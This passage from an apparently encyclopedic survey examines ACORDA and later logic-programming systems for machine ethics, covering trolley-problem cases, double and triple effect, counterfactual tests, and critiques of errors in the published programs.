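| Bystander | Throw the switch; watch | Throw the switch |
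| Footbridge, with a man and a rock | Watch; shove the rock | Shove the rock |
| Footbridge, with a man or a rock | Watch (man there); watch (rock there); shove the rock | Watch (man there); shove the rock |
| Loop Track, with a man on one loop and a rock on another | Turn the trolley towards the rock; watch | Turn the trolley towards the rock |
| Loop Track, with a man or a rock on a single loop | Watch (man there); watch (rock there); turn the trolley towards the rock | Watch (man there); turn the trolley towards the rock |
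| Loop Track, under triple effect | Watch (track empty); watch (man there); throw the switch (track empty); throw the switch (man there) | Watch (track empty); throw the switch (man there) |
| Man-in-front | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |
| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |

Where two scenarios remain at the end, they belong to different circumstances, so the agent still has one answer for each.

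Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote that the results agree with most people's judgments in experiments. The eight double effect rows match the verdicts they took from Mikhail, but the triple effect row permits a diversion that those verdicts forbid. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, a later survey of their work, they wrote that permitting the diversion agrees with experimental results and with most moral philosophers, which contradicts their earlier table of human judgments.

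The agreement also reflects how they wrote the programs. They described each case by hand, including what would count as an intentional killing, and already knew the verdict they wanted. The runs show that ACORDA can express the two principles and apply them to cases described this way, but not whether it could predict people's judgments on a new case.

In the published code for one Loop Track program, the ending is named "save(5)" but the constraint checks for "save_men", so this code would not rule out killing the man. The table shows that ACORDA did rule it out, which suggests an error in the printed code.

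The other problem is in the triple effect variant. If the side track is empty, watching and throwing the switch both lead to five deaths, yet only watching remains after the preference is applied. Counting deaths cannot explain this result, and the article gives no preference rule that does.

### The robot and the princess

Each trolley program contained a single moral principle, and Pereira and Saptawijaya left conflicts between moral rules for future work. In *Prospective Storytelling Agents* (2010), Lopes and Pereira created such a conflict in an animated story in which ACORDA controls the main character, a robot. The robot has to rescue a princess from a castle across a river. Two bridges cross the river, each with a guard whom the robot must defeat to cross.

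The robot reasons backward from the goal of rescue and finds three options: cross one bridge, cross the other, or stay where it is. Each option has a utility that represents the robot's chance of survival. As long as this chance is above a set threshold, the robot prefers the scenario that achieves more goals. If crossing is too dangerous, it abandons the rescue.

Pereira (2018), in *Should I kill or rather not?*, gave a version of the story with survival probabilities. The robot has a 70 percent chance of surviving against one guard, a ninja, and a 30 percent chance against the other, a giant spider. With no moral rules, it takes the safer bridge and kills the ninja. The princess rejects the robot for killing a human.

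The robot then receives a rule called "Gandhi", which forbids killing humans. This leaves only the spider's bridge, and the robot decides that a 30 percent chance is too low and stays behind. The princess is angry because nobody has saved her. A further rule, "Knight", requires the robot to save her at any cost. The robot can no longer stay behind, however poor its chances, so it fights the spider and dies.

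In *Bridging Two Realms*, Pereira and Saptawijaya called this moral updating, in which an agent adopts new ethical rules that may override the ones it already follows. The two rules in the story are compatible as long as one guard is not human. In the last round, both guards are ninjas, so crossing either bridge means killing a human, while staying behind means abandoning the princess.

If both rules were strict integrity constraints, like those in the trolley programs, they would together rule out every scenario. Lopes and Pereira therefore made the robot default, in such conflicts, to the scenario that violates the fewest constraints and achieves the most goals. Each option violates one constraint, but only crossing achieves the rescue goal, so the robot crosses. It fights the weaker ninja because that offers the better chance of survival. In Pereira's version, the princess calls it a murderer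 and rejects it again.

This default counts violations without weighing how serious they are. Killing a guard and failing to rescue the princess each count as one violation, and the agent breaks the tie in favor of rescue because the programmer also made rescue a goal. The moral rules are also no longer precepts the agent always obeys, since it may break one when it cannot satisfy them all.

Lopes and Pereira mentioned other ways to settle the conflict. The programmer can add preference rules or have the robot reason about the rules themselves. The robot can also ask the user, who acts as an oracle, for moral advice. The user then decides whether the robot should kill a guard or abandon the princess, although Lopes and Pereira did not describe how the robot incorporates the answer.

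## How well does ACORDA serve as a basis for machine ethics?

Under the doctrine of double effect, ACORDA rules out a killing only if the program classifies it as intentional, so its moral judgments are only as good as that classification.

### Who decides that a killing is intentional?

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that the programmer in effect tells such a program whether an outcome fits the moral rule. For instance, the Footbridge rule applies when a human stops the train and someone dies, regardless of what anyone intended.

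The objection is right about Bystander, where the programmer attached the label directly to the outcome of throwing the switch. It is too strong for Drop Man and Collapse Bridge, where the same two rules give different labels depending on what stops the trolley. However, those rules use a physical fact as a stand-in for intention, which does not work in Bystander. Suppose a programmer reused the Loop Track rules there. If John were heavy, his body would slow the trolley and the program would label his death intentional, even though the five would be safe without him. If he were light, nothing would slow the trolley, so the scenario would have no recorded ending and a constraint would remove it. In both cases, the agent would not throw the switch. The programmer has to recognise beforehand that John's death plays no part in the rescue and write a different rule.

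Berreby and colleagues instead described the trolley scenario without moral terms. They used a version of the event calculus, a logic for working out how events change the world over time. They divided the tracks into numbered sections and listed what each event requires and what it changes. A crash, for example, requires the trolley and a group of people to be on the same section, and it kills the group and stops the trolley. The program derives what each action causes and prevents from this description.

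A separate moral layer treats an event as undesirable if it violates a right, such as the right to life. In the program, an action is impermissible if it causes one undesirable event that prevents another. Pushing an onlooker off the bridge is therefore impermissible, because it causes a crash that stops the trolley before it reaches the five people. Throwing the switch is permissible because it directly prevents the crash with the five, and the death on the side track prevents nothing.

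This program derives whether a harm is a means or a side effect, a distinction the ACORDA programmer had to anticipate. It still equates using a harm as a means with intending it. Berreby and colleagues left a fuller account of intention, and the principle of triple effect, to future work.

### The counterfactual test

In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya later replaced the labels with a counterfactual test, which treats a harm as a means if the agent would not have achieved its goal without it. They acknowledged that a constraint against impermissible actions works only if the programmer describes the case in enough detail for the constraint to apply.

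One of their examples compares two ways of ending a war. Terror bombing kills civilians in order to frighten the enemy into surrender:

```
war_ends ← enemy_terrorised
enemy_terrorised ← civilians_killed
civilians_killed ← civilian_target_bombed
civilian_target_bombed ← terror_bombing
```

Tactical bombing destroys a military target and kills the same number of civilians nearby:

```
war_ends ← military_target_bombed
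military_target_bombed ← tactical_bombing
civilians_killed ← tactical_bombing
```

Their system, QUALM, answers the question in three steps adapted from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It first finds the assumption that explains what happened, here the decision to bomb. It then makes "civilians_killed" false by blocking only the rule that concludes it. Finally, it recomputes the consequences. In the first program the war no longer ends, so the deaths were a means and double effect forbids the bombing. In the second the war still ends, so the deaths were a side effect.

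The same question shows that double effect forbids the diversion in the Loop Track case, since the five survive only if the trolley hits the man. For triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya added a second question, whether the trolley would have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. Triple effect permits the diversion if he was already on the track, because the trolley would have hit him without a push, and forbids it if the agent pushed him there. The programmer still supplies the causal rules and decides which effects are bad, but no longer has to label any outcome as intentional.

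The test can fail when a result has more than one sufficient cause. Berreby and colleagues raised this problem for counterfactual definitions of causation in general. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken anyway. Similarly, suppose the enemy was already about to surrender for lack of fuel. The war would have ended without the civilian deaths, so the test would class them as a side effect, even though the bombers killed civilians in order to end the war.

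Pereira and Saptawijaya modelled two allied countries that carry out a terror bombing together. Either country's killings are enough to terrorise the enemy, so a test that removes only one country's killings would class them as a side effect. They therefore treated the raids as one joint action and asked what would have happened if neither country had killed civilians. This correctly classes the killings as a means of terrorising the enemy, but the programmer has to know to test both countries' killings together.

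A later example contains a mistake of this kind. In Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, an agent diverts the trolley onto a loop and pushes a heavy cart into its path, unaware that a heavy man is inside. The paper states that the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the man, which makes his death a means of saving them. But under the printed rules, the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley without him, so his death is a side effect.

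In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) raised a different objection, that logic programs such as QUALM's cannot properly represent mental states like belief and intention. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Double effect forbids that car's action and permits the other's, although the physical events are the same. ACORDA's trolley rules would treat the two cars alike.

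Their own system also represents intentions explicitly. To test whether a harm is a means, it removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. In their two trolley simulations, throwing the switch and pushing a man both passed the checks on intention, and only the test for means distinguished them. These two trolley cases therefore don't require explicit intentions, though cases like the two cars do.

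### Is the moral rule separate from the case?

Berreby and colleagues also complained that ACORDA needs a new program for each trolley case. Pereira and Saptawijaya had already answered part of this by pointing out that much of a program can be reused between variants. The rules for choosing between scenarios are less reusable.

One example is the special rule that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote for Footbridge with either a man or a rock. The second Loop Track variant has the same structure and needs the same fix, but the Footbridge rule checks for "stand_near(rock)", which does not appear in the Loop Track program. Their 2009 article contains no equivalent rule for that variant.

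Neither of the printed rules accounts for the triple effect results. The general preference checks for endings labelled "ni_kill", but this program labels its endings "standing_hitting" and "placing_hitting", so the preference eliminates none of the four scenarios that satisfy the constraints. The Footbridge rule eliminates none either.

A single general rule could have handled all three variants by comparing only scenarios with the same circumstances, eliminating the one with more deaths, and leaving the trolley alone in a tie. If the side track is empty, five people die whether the agent watches or throws the switch, so it watches. If a man is there, throwing the switch kills one person instead of five, so the agent throws it. The programs would have to record the number of deaths in every ending. ACORDA lets programmers write their own selection code, so the fault is in the published programs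 and can be fixed within the system.

One of the QUALM examples separates the rule from the case more successfully. An agent diverts a trolley in thick fog, believing that the side track leads away from the five. According to the program, the five would have survived even if the trolley had not hit the man on the side track, so double effect permits the diversion. When the fog lifts, the agent learns that the track loops back. The programmer adds only the fact that there is no fog, and the program now implies that the five would not have survived if the trolley had not hit the man, so double effect no longer permits the diversion. The agent can still defend its earlier decision as permissible given what it knew at the time.

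### Agreement with human judgment

The double effect programs match Mikhail's majority verdicts, including the one against diverting the trolley in Loop Track. However, 56 percent of participants in a psychology experiment that Pereira and Saptawijaya later cited thought this diversion was permissible. Either verdict therefore conflicts with the views of a large share of people, and the choice between double and triple effect determines which verdict a program gives.

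A much larger survey supports the idea of shared moral intuitions but shows that a yes-or-no verdict captures little of them. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 people's responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. Participants in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, which Awad and colleagues attributed to basic cognitive processes, but how acceptable they found each sacrifice varied substantially between countries. ACORDA sorts actions only into permissible and impermissible, so it cannot reproduce a ranking of three. It also cannot represent differences between countries unless the programmer writes a separate rule for each country.

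The trolley programs all use verdicts about human agents, and it is also unclear whether these are the right standard for machines. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cited an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which participants judged the same kind of dilemma differently when a robot, rather than a human, was deciding.

Saptawijaya and Pereira suggested that ACORDA also resembles human moral thinking in how it reaches a verdict. According to the dual-process model in psychology, people judge partly by quick emotional reactions and partly by slower, deliberate reasoning. They likened ACORDA's ban on intentional killing to the emotional reactions, and its later comparison of deaths to the deliberate reasoning. The parallel is loose. ACORDA has to work out the consequences of an action before it can classify a killing as intentional, so applying the ban requires much of the same reasoning as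 comparing deaths.

### Looking more than one step ahead

ACORDA considers only the immediate consequences of a choice. To overcome this limit, Pereira and Han developed a successor, Evolution Prospection, that can compare whole sequences of choices (*Evolution Prospection in Decision Making*, 2009). It uses the well-founded semantics instead of stable models, so a rule such as "a ← not a" no longer halts the agent.

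The new system distinguishes three kinds of commitment. The agent can never reverse a hard commitment, while an ongoing commitment lasts until the agent commits to the opposite. A temporary commitment affects only the next step, although it stays in the agent's history. In one example, John buys a flexible airline ticket, which is an ongoing commitment, and cancels it when his mother falls ill. If he has just spent his money on a car, he instead buys a cheaper ticket that he cannot cancel. This is a hard commitment, so he loses what he paid for the ticket when his mother falls ill.

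Pereira and Han's best-known moral example, from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, involves only one step. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says both will die if she refuses. Her four options in the program are to let both die, choose the first child, choose the second, or flip a coin. A preference for fewer deaths eliminates the first option. The program then chooses the coin flip because it makes Sophie less likely to feel guilty. The programmer set the probability of guilt at 0.5 if she flips a coin and 1 if she chooses a child herself.

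This outcome depends on the two numbers and the choice of moral rule. If the program had contained the trolley programs' ban on intentional killing, and had counted giving up a child as intentional killing, the only remaining option would have been to let both children die.

Another of their examples does look two steps ahead. A general called David can defend only one of two cities, one with 1,000 inhabitants and the other with 2,000. If he considered only the immediate result, he would save the larger city. But David knows that he can attack the enemy the next day, and that a man in the smaller city has secret information that would let him attack a large enemy city. That attack would give him a 90 percent chance of winning the war, compared with 1 percent for an attack on a small city, so he saves the smaller city.

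Looking further ahead changes the decision, but the final comparison is based only on the chance of winning, so the extra 1,000 people in the larger city no longer affect it. To include them, a programmer would have to write a preference that weighs their lives against the chance of victory. The programmer also entered the next day's opportunity by hand.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly with each step. Three options a day give 243 sequences over five days. In Pereira and Han's example of a five-day schedule, football matches and a work deadline leave only six sequences. The system then prompts the user for further preferences until one sequence remains.

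### Adding uncertainty

The ACORDA trolley programs treat every outcome as certain. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, combined Evolution Prospection with the probabilistic language P-log to remove this assumption.

In the revised Bystander case, the five people may help one another off the track. Each gets help with probability 0.6. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help dies with probability 0.4. Each person's chance of dying is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five, which gives 0.54. This is less than the one death that throwing the switch would cause, so the agent leaves the trolley alone. If the chance of dying despite help is 0.6, the result is 1.27 and the agent throws the switch.

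This calculation is wrong as a measure of expected deaths because it ignores outcomes in which some but not all of the five die. The expected number of deaths from watching is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so throwing the switch would save about two lives on average. Even if everyone who got help survived, the expected number of deaths from watching would be two. The agent should therefore throw the switch in both versions. The program still uses the "ni_kill" label from ACORDA.

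Their revised Footbridge case drops the ban on intentional killing and relies on expected utility. Ian can shove a man off the bridge in the hope that he will survive the fall and divert the trolley, but the man may later take revenge. In one run, the five are certain to die if Ian does nothing, the man is certain to survive and divert the trolley if Ian shoves him, and the chance of revenge is 60 percent. Ian still does nothing, because the programmer gave revenge a utility of −10, which makes the score for shoving −6, compared with −5 for doing nothing. Han and colleagues acknowledged that in such a case the agent puts its own safety first.

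In a third example, the program infers intention from evidence. A jury knows that a man died on the track and that Ian was on the bridge, but nobody saw what happened. If Ian was not running and the bridge was not slippery, the program puts the probability of an intentional shove at 0.97, above the 0.95 threshold for a guilty verdict. If he was running on a slippery bridge, the probability is 0.05 and the verdict is not guilty. If the jury knows only that the bridge was not slippery, the probability is about 0.8, and the program gives no verdict until there is more evidence. The programmer supplied all of these probabilities, but the program no longer takes Ian's intention as given.

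### ACORDA and later systems

By 2016, ACORDA was one of three systems with separate roles. In *Logic programming systems affording morality experiments*, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) presented it alongside Probabilistic EPA (Evolution Prospection with P-log) and QUALM, which they developed for the book containing this chapter. In a companion chapter, *Modeling morality using logic programming*, they still used ACORDA for permissibility in the trolley cases. QUALM handled counterfactuals and changes to an agent's moral rules, including a new version of the story of the robot and the princess. It can also store and reuse earlier answers. They still relied on the two older systems for preferences and probabilities, so an agent that needed all of these abilities would have to combine the systems.

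None of this work provides good evidence about speed. Pereira and Saptawijaya gave no running times for the ACORDA trolley programs, the largest of which had four scenarios left to compare. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord timed their system, using 38 or 39 formulas per case. Simulating an action took about one second, and the moral checks added roughly another second for the two cases together. They expected efficiency problems on larger cases because no procedure can settle every question in a logic as expressive as theirs.

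Other researchers have continued to use logic programming for machine ethics. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia extended their approach from double effect to various ethical theories. They returned to causation in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018). Like ACORDA, their programs represent the alternatives as stable models, but they combine the event calculus with answer set programming, a general method for solving problems with stable models. In the 2023 lecture *Ethics and LP*, Calegari also presented moral permissibility and the dual-process model as subjects for logic programming.
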